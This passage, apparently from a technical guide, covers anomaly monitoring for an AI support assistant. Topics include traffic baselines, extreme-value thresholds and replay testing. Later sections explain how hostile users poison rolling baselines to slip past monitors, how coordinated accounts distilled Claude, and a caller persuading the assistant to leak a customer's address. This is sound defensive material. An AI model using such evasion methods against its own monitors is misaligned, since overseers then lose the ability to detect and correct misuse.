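User reports can also be hard to trace to a cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated growing complaints about its coding agent, Codex, around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The main product figures showed nothing unusual. The team modelled hourly user retention by model, software version, hardware and other features, and found slight problems with some older machines. It also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. No single large fault explained the complaints, which were partly due to changes in how people used Codex. In a growing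 share of sessions, the software summarised the conversation and continued from the summary, which makes answers less accurate when repeated. People were also connecting more external tools.

The support assistant's operator can make complaints more useful by recording them, like any other series, as a share of conversations and separately for each version. If 1% of conversations lead to a complaint and an update doubles that rate, then on a day when half the customers are on each version, the operator will receive about 60 complaints from customers on the old version and 120 from those on the new one.

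## Traffic without a daily or weekly rhythm

So far the support assistant has had either 500 conversations every hour or busy days and quiet nights. Suppose the operator lets other companies connect their software to it. One of these clients saves up its customers' emails and sends 3,000 of them in one hour, at 10:00 on Tuesday one week and at 15:00 on Thursday the next.

A baseline that compares each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks fails twice here. It flags the job when it arrives, and the job then raises the average for later weeks. With a four-week average, the expected volume for Tuesdays at 10:00 rises from 500 to 1,250, so an ordinary Tuesday looks like a 60% drop.

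Agents further weaken the link between traffic and the calendar. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) calls a workload agentic when one user request can start a long loop of model and tool calls without human input in between. A task started at 17:00 may therefore still be sending requests at midnight.

Product changes cause traffic shifts that don't appear in any earlier week. *AgentLogs* (2026) counts the daily sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agents. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were review requests, which are rare at other times. This spike probably occurred because GitHub briefly recorded review requests differently. Excluding that spike, sessions rose to about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September.

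### What request traces show

Engineers who design servers for language models collect *traces*, which are records of when requests arrive and how long they are. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) recorded traffic at a regional provider that served OpenAI's models to over 3,000 users. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a global marketplace for many models. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform for general-purpose agents.

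| Trace | Requests and period | Rhythm | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10.3 million, 213 days | Daily and weekly in chat, none in requests from software | Not reported by client |
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.54 billion, four months | Daily, with afternoon peaks | 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of one model's requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.48 billion, four months | No pronounced daily pattern in volume | Busiest 5% of seconds held 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests |
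| Zheng and colleagues | 11.7 million, two weeks | Workday pattern in tasks started by users, much flatter in tasks started by agents | 5% of sessions made 56% of requests |

The usual model of request arrivals is a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. The gaps between requests then have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1. Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1, which means requests come in bursts. If the coefficient is 2 and the gaps are independent, the variance of an hourly count is about four times its mean. At an average of 500 requests an hour, the standard deviation of the count is then about 45, compared with about 22 for a Poisson process.

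No single distribution fitted the gaps between requests for every model. A gamma distribution fitted best for one model and a Weibull distribution for another, while the exponential distribution of a Poisson process was good enough for a third. Burstiness also changes over time. One large model had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic on Thursday and Friday. Wang and colleagues estimated burstiness for each 20-minute period and found that it varied sharply within a day. Limits from a distribution fitted on Monday may therefore be wrong by Thursday, which is another reason to take percentiles from a long stretch of data.

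Some AI traffic is much less bursty. For two reasoning models, Xiang and colleagues found arrivals close to a Poisson process, partly because people read each answer before they send the next message. The ten largest of 25,913 clients sent only half of the requests to one of these models. Agent traffic also does not always remove the rhythm. Agents started 36% of the tasks in the trace by Zheng and colleagues, but total requests on weekday nights still fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Most of the repeated automated tasks ran about every 30 minutes or more often, which adds about the same number of requests to every hour.

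These traces contain times and lengths but no refusals, so they are evidence only about volume and client mix. The older ones also predate most agent traffic. *TraceLab* (2026) notes that public traces mostly cover chat, software requests and code completion, and leave out the pauses and tool-triggered calls of coding agents. In 24-hour traces from three agent applications, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spend far more time idle than running and can resume after long breaks.

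### Testing for a rhythm

Before adjusting a series for the calendar, the operator should check that it has a rhythm. The standard tool is the autocorrelation, which compares each hour's value xₜ with the value k hours earlier:

rₖ = mean[(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₋ₖ − x̄)] / mean[(xₜ − x̄)²].

Here x̄ is the overall mean. A daily rhythm gives a high value at k = 24, and a weekly one at k = 168. If hours are unrelated to each other, a baseline of 1,000 hours gives values between about −0.06 and 0.06 in 95% of cases.

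For traffic that alternates between 900 requests an hour by day and 100 by night, r₂₄ is almost 1. If a client adds a job of 3,000 requests in a random 5% of hours, the day-night pattern contributes 160,000 to the variance and the jobs contribute 427,500, so r₂₄ falls to 0.27. That is still clear evidence of a rhythm, but adjusting the total for the time of day would reduce its standard deviation by only 15%. Splitting the traffic and testing each part works much better, because r₂₄ is near zero for the job client and almost 1 for everyone else.

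A high r₂₄ can also occur without a daily rhythm. Steady growth raises the autocorrelation at every lag, and a job that runs every six hours produces peaks at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. The operator should therefore plot all lags up to about a week and look for a day-night pattern, which has a peak at 24 hours and a trough at 12. If a few enormous jobs dominate the calculation, replacing the counts with ranks limits the jobs' influence.

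Each series needs its own test for a daily or weekly rhythm, and its spread needs a separate test. In the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, volume had no pronounced daily pattern, but second-to-second fluctuations were smallest around midday and largest late at night. The operator can find such a pattern by computing the autocorrelation of the squared deviations from the mean.

If neither test shows a rhythm, the operator should pool all hours into one envelope. Splitting four weeks of such data into 24 groups has no benefit and leaves only 28 values in each. The next value in a group then has a 3.4% chance of exceeding even the largest of them, so the split more than triples a 1% false-alarm rate.

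### What a cycle makes possible

PeriodicCALM, which Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) developed for machinery, shows how much a reliable cycle is worth. It extends CALM, a detector that flags values rarely seen in normal data, and works as follows:

1. Run CALM to find candidate anomalies.
2. In separate training data without anomalies, compute a low and a high percentile in a short window at every point, and widen this range by the standard deviation of the whole training series.
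3. Average the ranges over all cycles, so that every position in the cycle has its own envelope.
4. Keep a candidate only if it falls outside the envelope for its position.

On simulated compressor vibrations, CALM flagged the machine's regular impulses as faults. In the best case, the envelope raised the share of correct alarms from 9.4% to 97.4% without missing more anomalies. In a second simulation, with weaker dependence between neighbouring values, the envelope removed at most ten false alarms from 3,500 points. On nine one-second recordings from a real gas compressor, it rejected about 65% of CALM's alarms, and the researchers judged those rejections by eye.

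The user has to supply the cycle length and should have at least three full cycles of training data, which is three weeks for a weekly rhythm. The method doesn't yet handle several cycles at once, such as a week and a billing month. It can also miss request volumes that are unusual only for their point in the cycle. The envelope can only remove alarms, so 900 requests at 03:00 would go unnoticed if 900 is a common daytime value.

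Without a cycle, the monitor can no longer detect values that are normal overall but abnormal for the time. If 900 requests an hour are normal by day and arrivals follow a Poisson process, the standard deviation is 30, so an hour with 1,050 is five standard deviations above the mean. If hours with 100 and 900 requests come in random order, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 400, so 1,050 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Other information, such as a schedule of clients' planned jobs or the senders' identities, has to replace the time of day or week.

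### When the client mix changes

In an ordinary hour, the assistant refuses 10 of 500 requests. The email client's job adds 3,000 requests, and because these are routine, the assistant refuses only 6 of them (0.2%). The refusal share therefore falls from 2% to 0.46%, or 16 of 3,500 requests. This is below the lower limit of 0.8% (4 refusals in 500), even though neither the model nor any existing client has changed.

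The job can also hide a fault. If the assistant refuses 4% of the other clients' requests in that hour, the overall refusal rate is 26 in 3,500, or 0.74%. The alarm then indicates unusually few refusals while the other clients are getting twice as many as usual. Xiang and colleagues observed the same effect with prompt length. One model's average input became shorter between midnight and morning because a large client with short inputs sent more requests, though the length of that client's inputs barely changed.

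**Separate baselines for large clients** are the most direct remedy. Xiang and colleagues report that the largest clients are stable in most respects except their request rate. A client's refusal share should therefore be easier to monitor than its volume. Tracking 29 large clients separately and the rest as one group would produce 30 series, each of which adds false alarms. To keep false alarms to about 1% of hours in total, each series needs an upper limit that only one hour in 3,000 exceeds. Estimating such a limit directly from past values takes about a year of data.

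**Reweighting to a fixed client mix** keeps a single series. The operator computes each client's refusal rate pᵢ and combines the rates with the weights wᵢ from the baseline period:

adjusted share = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ.

Suppose client A normally sends 50% of requests with 1% refusals, client B 30% with 2%, and all others 20% with 4.5%. The adjusted share is 2.0%, and it stays there if B sends ten times its usual volume. However, the adjusted share is noisier when a group sends few requests. If the others send 20 requests in an hour instead of their usual 100, its standard deviation rises from 0.62 to 1.04 percentage points. A client that sends nothing has no refusal rate, and a new client has no weight, so its problems don't appear in the series until the operator updates the mix.

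Counting refusals per thousand requests instead of per hour gives every value the same precision. The assistant normally refuses about 20 requests in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A block of 1,000 requests takes two hours to fill at the usual rate but ten hours on a night with 100 requests an hour, so detection is slower when traffic is low. Blocks also don't solve the mixing problem. During the job, six out of seven requests in each block come from the email client, which lowers the expected number of refusals to about five.

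A thousand requests from agents may contain far less information than a thousand unrelated requests, because many can come from the same session. In the trace by Zheng and colleagues, the median session made two requests, but one session in 100 made more than 250. An agent that repeats a forbidden request 40 times adds 40 refusals from a single problem. Measuring how many sessions per thousand had at least one refusal avoids this overcounting, but a session can't be counted until it ends or reaches a cutoff set by the operator.

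**Ratios in place of volumes** help most with launches and growth. GitHub's fall from 3,000 to 840 sessions a day would breach any fixed limit on volume, but the share of sessions that fail could stay comparable. The limits for a ratio depend on the number of requests. For a refusal rate of 2%, they are about 0.8% and 3.6% with 500 requests, and about 1.5% and 2.6% with 3,500. Since a ratio doesn't show outages or surges, the operator also needs a crude limit on volume, such as an alarm when an hour passes without any requests.

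### Extreme-value thresholds

The operator with 30 series needs a limit that only one hour in 3,000 exceeds, but has just six weeks of data. The operator can use extreme-value theory to extrapolate. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Its shape parameter γ describes how heavy the tail is, and its scale parameter σ describes how spread out those amounts are.

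Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, built a monitoring method called SPOT on this result:

1. Collect about 1,000 values and set a preliminary threshold t at their 98th percentile.
2. Fit γ and σ to the excesses above t.
3. Choose a risk q, the acceptable chance that a normal value raises an alarm, and compute the alarm limit z.
4. Flag every new value above z and leave it out of the fit. If a value lies between t and z, add it to the excesses and update the limit.

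With n values so far and N excesses among them, the limit is

z = t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1].

When γ is zero, this becomes t + σ · ln(N/(qn)).

The small customer's hourly token use averages 1,000 and follows an exponential distribution. In 1,000 hours, about 20 values exceed a threshold of 3,900 tokens, and the average excess is 1,000 tokens. With γ = 0 and a risk of one in 3,000, the limit is about 8,000 tokens, which may be higher than any value in the baseline.

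The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on the estimate of γ, which has a standard error of about 0.2 with 20 excesses. If the true γ is 0.2 and σ is unchanged, the limit should be about 10,200, and the customer exceeds 8,000 about three times as often as intended. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) therefore requires at least 30 excesses in the top 2% of scores, which would take 1,500 hours of the customer's data. It also limits threshold changes to 5% per window so that a few extreme values can't move the threshold far.

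In tests by Siffer and colleagues on artificial normal data with a risk of 0.1%, the limit came close to its true value, and the size of the initial sample made little difference in the long run. On a 15-minute recording of network traffic, SPOT caught 86% of the attack flows and wrongly flagged under 4% of the others. Later studies leave some doubt about the most extreme limits. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the approach can in principle reach rates too low to measure directly from the available data, but it tests only 1% and 0.1%. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's limit by an extra factor, so q isn't the only setting to tune.

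SPOT assumes that values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. It is poorly suited to a client that alternates between small requests and huge jobs, or to refusal counts, which take only a few whole-number values. Dependence also makes alarms cluster. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026) measures this clustering with the extremal index, which it estimates as the number of unbroken runs of exceedances divided by the number of exceedances. If 20 exceedances occur in five runs, because an agent was busy for several hours each time, the index is 0.25 and the operator has roughly five independent observations of the tail instead of 20.

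For drifting series, Siffer and colleagues first subtract a moving average of recent normal values. This average follows gradual faults, so the method misses them. The method leaves flagged values out of the average, so after a sudden rise above the limit, the alarm continues for as long as the rise lasts. Old peaks can also keep the upper limit too high, as happened in the second half of a series of magnetic-field measurements from a satellite, where the method still used large peaks from the first half. Keeping only the most recent peaks would solve this but leave fewer for estimating the tail.

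### Several window lengths at once

When traffic follows a calendar, the operator also knows how long to add up data, usually a day or a week. When it doesn't, the operator has to expect jobs that last an hour, agents that run all afternoon and launches that last for weeks. Monitoring several window lengths at once covers all of them. The table gives the size of three changes in the assistant's refusals, in standard deviations of each window's total, assuming 500 independent requests an hour.

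| Change | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 extra refusals in one hour | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lasting rise from 2% to 3% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 20.7 |
| Lasting rise from 2% to 2.2% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

No single window detects all three. Using four gives four chances of a false alarm, but a Bonferroni correction would be too strict because the windows share data. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025), which tests many possible changepoints at once, sets its thresholds by simulation. It generates many series without a change and chooses thresholds that about 5% of them cross within a given number of observations. Its simulations use independent noise. For bursty traffic, the operator should instead build the simulated series from blocks of past data, as in the block bootstrap for CUSUM, with blocks long enough to contain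 whole jobs.

### Clients with no history

The email client's first job arrives before it has any baseline. The operator can start from similar clients and shift the weight to the client's own data as they accumulate. Let p₀ be the average refusal rate of similar clients and s the standard deviation between their rates. After n requests with r refusals, the estimated rate is

(m·p₀ + r)/(m + n), where m = p₀(1 − p₀)/s² − 1.

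The number m is the weight given to similar clients, measured in requests. If other clients that send batches of email have an average refusal rate of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, m is about 550. After 550 requests, the client's own data count as much as the other clients' average. After the first job of 3,000 requests with 6 refusals, the estimated rate is 0.25%.

The result depends on which clients count as similar. If the batch clients' rates follow a beta distribution, the usual model for proportions that vary, about one in eight has a rate of 0.2% or less, so the new client is unremarkable. Among chat clients with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, only about one in 1,000 would have a rate that low, and the job would look like a fault. How a client sends requests and what it uses the assistant for are therefore better criteria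 for similarity than its size or industry.

The first limits for a client have to allow for differences between clients as well as chance. For a job of 3,000 requests, the combined standard deviation is 0.33 percentage points. Once the client's own rate of 0.2% is well established, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 points, so the limits can be about a quarter as wide. Until then, moderate faults may go unnoticed, and a fault present from the first job becomes part of the client's baseline unless someone reads a sample of the early answers.

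Similar clients are less useful for predicting a new client's volume, because request rate varies the most even for established clients. The operator can ask new clients what jobs they plan to run and set a provisional limit based on their contracted volume. A surge beyond that limit may come from an unannounced job, a loop in the client's software or a group of hostile accounts, and the operator can't tell which from the refusal share alone.

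## Users who act against the monitor

A company usually doesn't try to hide a looping script or an unannounced batch job. A fraud ring that wants other people's account details from the support assistant does try to hide its requests, because it can continue for longer if they look normal. The ring can influence the monitor's limits, because the operator computes the baseline from traffic that includes the ring's requests. It can also spread its activity over hundreds of accounts, each of which may look normal.

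### Contaminated baselines

Long before language models, researchers studied how attackers could distort a baseline. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined a detector that learned the usual traffic volumes on backbone networks, the main lines of the internet, and flagged departures from them, such as floods of requests meant to overload a service. An attacker who added traffic during the learning period could make the detector miss a later flood. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a summary by five of the same researchers, reports that a 10% increase in average traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. Contaminating the data over several weeks also worked, even though the researchers removed all flagged traffic before each retraining.

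They defended the detector by replacing the variance, its measure of spread, with the median absolute deviation. Such robust methods make weaker assumptions about the data but may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far contamination can go. Their detector computes the average of past data points, called the centre, and flags any new point that lies more than a fixed radius away. For the assistant, the points could be embeddings of customers' messages. Let n be the number of points in the original baseline, i the number of hostile points added since, and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If all new points are hostile and the detector never discards old data,

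D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector keeps the window at n points, D can reach i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by five radii takes at least 147,000 hostile points if the detector keeps all data, but only 5,000 if it keeps the window fixed. Keeping all data is much safer, but Huang and colleagues point out that such a baseline becomes less and less able to follow legitimate changes.

Hostile users rarely send all the traffic. If they send a share ν, the genuine points keep pulling the centre back, and its expected displacement never exceeds

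ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attempt lasts. With 5% of the traffic, hostile users can move the centre by at most 5.3% of the radius on average. Moving it by a full radius would take half of all traffic.

This bound assumes that genuine traffic stays centred where it was and that the detector accepts all of it. The second assumption fails if the centre moves far enough for the detector to reject genuine messages. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a set level, the operator stops updating the baseline and restores an earlier, safe one. With a level of 1%, the bound for 5% of the traffic rises only to 6.3%. However, a harmless phone launch could also trigger the safeguard, which would stop the baseline from adapting when it needs to.

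Helm and colleagues found that if a monitor learns from recent data and its baseline adapts to legitimate change, the baseline also adapts to hostile change that is gradual enough. They also claim that every possible monitor faces this trade-off, but have not proved it. The proof for rolling baselines relies on simplifying assumptions, and the simulations did not include attackers who coordinate or react to the monitor.

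Switching to CUSUM doesn't remove the problem if its mean and standard deviation come from a rolling window. Helm and colleagues suggest that running CUSUM alongside ordinary limits may still give users less room to evade both.

### Limiting how far the baseline can move

Comparing the rolling limits with a fixed reference shows how far they have moved, and capping their movement gives staff time to react. The assistant's upper limit is 18 refusals in 500 conversations, or 3.6%. If the software may raise this limit by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, it takes at least 14 weeks to reach 5%, the correct limit for a refusal share of 3%. A separate alarm set to go off when the rolling limit is 0.5 points above the fixed one would do so at 4.1%, after five weeks of the fastest allowed rise.

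A limit of 4.1% corresponds to a refusal share between 2.3% and 2.4%, so the alarm comes after about a third of the rise. A slower rise triggers the alarm later but can't move the limit any further before it does. A faster rise outpaces the capped limit and causes exceedances. The permitted gap shouldn't be much smaller than 0.5 points, because chance can move a limit estimated from six weeks of data by about 0.2 points in either direction.

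The cap also delays adaptation to harmless changes. The table shows what happens if a phone launch raises the refusal share to 3% overnight and nobody approves a new baseline.

| Weeks since the launch | Capped upper limit | Gap to the fixed limit | Exceedances per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 0 points | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.5 points | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 1.0 points | 0.4 |
| 14 | 5.0% | 1.4 points | 0.1 |

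This produces roughly 160 exceedances over the 14 weeks, compared with about 15 in a normal period of the same length. Staff can avoid most of them by approving a reset soon after the launch. The lower limit needs a cap too, because a fall in refusals may mean the assistant has started answering requests it should refuse.

A fixed reference is only as trustworthy as the period it comes from. Helm and colleagues note that anyone already active in that period influences the standard for all later behaviour. Staff who review the reference should therefore check which accounts contributed to it as well as whether the answers were acceptable.

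**Weights** can stop one client from setting the limits for everyone. Suppose the operator keeps a baseline of message lengths, and one client sends 20% of all messages. If that client's messages are all longer than anyone else's, one of them sets the 99th percentile. Capping each client's weight at 5% of the total wouldn't help, because any client with more than 1% can still determine the 99th percentile alone. With a cap of 0.5%, a single client can raise the limit only to the other clients' 99.5th percentile.

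A cap of 0.5% requires at least 200 clients. It can also make the ordinary traffic of a large, honest client look unusual, so such a client needs its own baseline. The cap fails if one person can open 100 accounts that each count as a separate client.

**Leaving flagged data out of the baseline** keeps a hostile burst from raising the limits. But some flagged values are normal, and removing them gradually tightens the limits. If the software drops every value above the current limit before it computes the next 99th percentile, each recalculation cuts off about another 1% of normal values. After ten recalculations, the limit flags about 10% of them. Staff should therefore exclude only values they have confirmed as hostile or faulty, though confirming them takes time. Hostile data that stayed within the limits would still remain in the baseline, as the network experiments showed.

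Another way to screen new data is to measure their effect. Huang and colleagues describe this method for a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. The software trains one version of the filter with a new message and one without it, tests both on messages with known labels, and discards the new message if it causes substantially more errors. The method rejected every message in one type of attack. Training on the screened data also raised the share of spam that the filter recognised from 80% to 87%, but lowered the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly from 98% to 95%. The assistant's operator can adapt the method by storing a few past hours with known faults and checking that every new envelope still flags them.

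A reviewer can still wrongly approve a reset if a hostile change coincides with a plausible explanation, such as a sale. Before approving a reset, the reviewer should break the increase down by account to check whether the explanation fits the accounts that caused it.

An attacker may also want to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the monitor off. Grouping all alarms from one client into a single incident prevents that client from overwhelming the staff, but it can hide an unrelated fault affecting the same client.

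### Finding accounts that work together

An account that changes slowly can shift its own rolling baseline, but it has much less influence on a baseline computed from many similar accounts. Suppose 99% of small shops connected to the assistant send fewer than 120 questions a day. A shop that grows from 40 to 400 questions a day over a year may never look unusual compared with its own recent past, but it passes 120 long before the year ends.

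Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described a similar signal to CNBC, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Suspicious accounts may send thousands of requests where others send a few dozen. Another sign is the sudden appearance of a very large number of new accounts.

Comparing an account with similar ones also flags honest accounts. Among 10,000 honest accounts, a limit at the 99th percentile flags about 100, including shops that are simply successful. If many accounts in the group are hostile, they influence the limit.

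Totals across linked accounts can reveal activity that no single account shows. Suppose accounts send an average of two questions a day, with a standard deviation of two, and 300 linked accounts send six each. Each account is only two standard deviations above the average, which is unremarkable. Together they send 1,800 questions instead of the expected 600. If accounts behave independently, that is about 35 standard deviations above the expected total.

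The links between accounts must come from information other than the quantity being tested. If the software groups the 300 busiest accounts, their total will always be high. Shared payment methods or internet addresses are better evidence, but they also connect honest people, such as colleagues in one office, so a single shared address is a reason to investigate accounts, not to close them. Those colleagues may also all write on the same day when a product fails, so the limits for a group should come from the past totals of similar groups. Collecting payment and address information also reduces users' privacy.

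### What providers have reported

The best-documented cases involve *distillation*, training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

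| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

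This is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic explains that a typical prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, may seem harmless on its own. The pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Timing was also informative, because nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

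The accounts often belonged to networks that resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such mixing weakens any measure based on an account's average behaviour, because the ordinary requests dilute the unusual ones. Closing individual accounts had little lasting effect, since new ones replaced them. Anthropic responded with classifiers for suspicious prompts, tools for finding coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which the networks had exploited most. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

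These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it did not publish the underlying records. According to Adevărul, the three companies did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment. The account is more useful as a description of the signals a provider can use than as an independent measurement of the problem.

A later campaign was harder to distinguish from ordinary use because many of the requests came from real customers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* summarises Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as its own and used the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes to Moonshot 5,380 fraudulent accounts and more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. If those accounts produced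 all the exchanges, each averaged about 46 a day, which may not be unusual for a busy user.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced data harvesting by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning and make it harder to probe that reasoning repeatedly through reseller networks. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The reduction is hard to verify from outside, and a provider can count only the extraction it recognises.

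Anthropic puts the system's false-positive rate at less than 0.1%. Even a rate that low can affect many honest users if hostile ones are rare. If one account in 1,000 is hostile and a system with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags all the hostile accounts, about half of the accounts it flags will be innocent.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banned groups of coordinated accounts with other aims. One was linked to Rybar, a content network of Russian origin, and another posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The dating scam used both hand-typed prompts and an automated chatbot, so a monitor that looked only for automated traffic could have missed part of it.

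In another case, the content of the requests was more revealing than their number. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write and edit reports on its work running social media accounts. Those reports showed how the group tried to stay unnoticed and what it knew about the platforms' detection systems.

### What usage statistics cannot reveal

A provider sees only the part of a campaign that happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious campaigns are seldom limited to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. A group that writes its messages with one provider's model and translates them with another's might look unremarkable to both. Sharing technical indicators can help the providers link the activity, but only after at least one of them has noticed something suspicious.

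No baseline can detect a single harmful request. Suppose a caller persuades the assistant to reveal another customer's address, which it should have refused to do. That hour has nine refusals instead of ten, out of 500 conversations. No percentile, changepoint test or linked-account total can distinguish that difference from chance.

The operator has to check the individual conversation to catch such a request. A classifier can screen every answer before the customer sees it, but if it wrongly flags 1% of them, about 120 of the assistant's 12,000 daily conversations will need a second look, and more if conversations contain several answers. For account details, it is safer to prevent the mistake by letting the assistant open a customer's record only after that customer has logged in.

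## Testing the monitor and responding to its alarms

Before relying on the monitor, the operator can measure what it misses with a *replay test*. The tester inserts changes of known size at known times into stored traffic, then runs the traffic through the monitor hour by hour, as if it were live.

### Replaying past traffic with planted changes

Suppose the operator of the support assistant has 26 weeks of records. The test could run as follows:

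1. Use the first six weeks to compute the baseline and set the thresholds. Keep the other 20 weeks for testing.
2. Run the monitor on those 20 weeks unaltered, count the alarms and check whether any of them had a real cause.
3. Pick a starting hour and a change, for instance from 2% to 3% refusals. From that hour on, relabel each answered conversation as refused with probability (0.03 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 1.02%.
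4. Record how many hours pass before the first alarm. Repeat this for each of the 140 days, then for other sizes of change.

Relabelling preserves the real timing and bursts of the traffic, but it doesn't test the classifier that counts refusals. The operator should therefore also introduce a few real faults into a copy of the assistant, for example by deleting the refund page.

The table shows the approximate results to expect from the test if conversations are independent. It compares the hourly CUSUM described earlier with a simple upper limit of 22 refusals an hour.

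| Refusal share | CUSUM: average delay | CUSUM: found within a day | Limit of 22: average delay | Limit of 22: found within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 17 days | Under 5% | 46 days | 2% |
| 2.5% | 32 hours | About half | 9.5 days | 10% |
| 2.75% | 12 hours | 93% | 3 days | 26% |
| 3% | 7 hours | Over 99% | 33 hours | 53% |
| 4% | 3 hours | Over 99% | 4 hours | Over 99% |
| 2% (no change) | False alarm every 5,600 hours | – | False alarm every 4,000 hours | – |

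The smallest shift in the table that the CUSUM found within a day in at least nine out of ten trials was a rise to 2.75%, compared with a rise to 4% for the simple limit.

With 140 trials, a detection rate of 93% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The false-alarm rate is much harder to verify. Even a monitor with an average run length of only 1,120 hours has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in twenty weeks (3,360 hours), so the operator needs the longer artificial histories that a block bootstrap provides. The operator can also usefully report the chance of at least one false alarm by a given date, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does for a monitor of question-answering models. For the CUSUM, that chance is about 12% within 30 days.

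A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the size of the change. In one replay, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams, allowing alarms in 5% of them, and checked the thresholds on 2,000 others. The best configuration detected the real change in 6.7% of streams, barely more often than it would have raised an alarm by chance. On artificial data, one monitor detected a shift of 0.3 within three turns in 45% of streams and a shift of 0.5 in nearly all of them. One of the study's detectors failed to transfer to other models, so the operator should repeat the replay with new data after a model update.

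Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a similar test on census data. He simulated 30 days without a change, then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The population stability index, a common measure of the difference between two histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 unchanged days when each day had 50 records, but on fewer than two of them when each day had 200. Another method almost never raised a false alarm but also missed nearly every shift. False alarms would probably be more common in live use, because Singh drew every unchanged day at random from the reference data, which left out the ordinary variation between days.

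Probes also need a test with graded changes. Chauvin and colleagues published their altered models as TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing methods of detecting model changes.

### Scores that flatter a detector

Many published comparisons of anomaly detectors use *point adjustment*, which counts every hour of a long fault as detected if the detector flags even one hour of it.

Suppose a fault lasts 100 of 1,000 hours, and a useless detector flags 5% of all hours at random. It flags about 5 hours of the fault and 45 others, so its precision is 10%, its recall is 5% and its F1 score is 0.07. With point adjustment, flagging any hour of the fault counts as detecting all 100, and the detector has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. If it does, its recall rises to 100%, its precision to about 69% (100/145) and its F1 score to 0.82. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives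 an example in which point adjustment raises a detector's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85.

The idea behind the rule is reasonable, since staff need only one alert to start investigating, but that alert has to come early. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) therefore adds a decay factor, so that the score also depends on how quickly a detector finds an anomaly.

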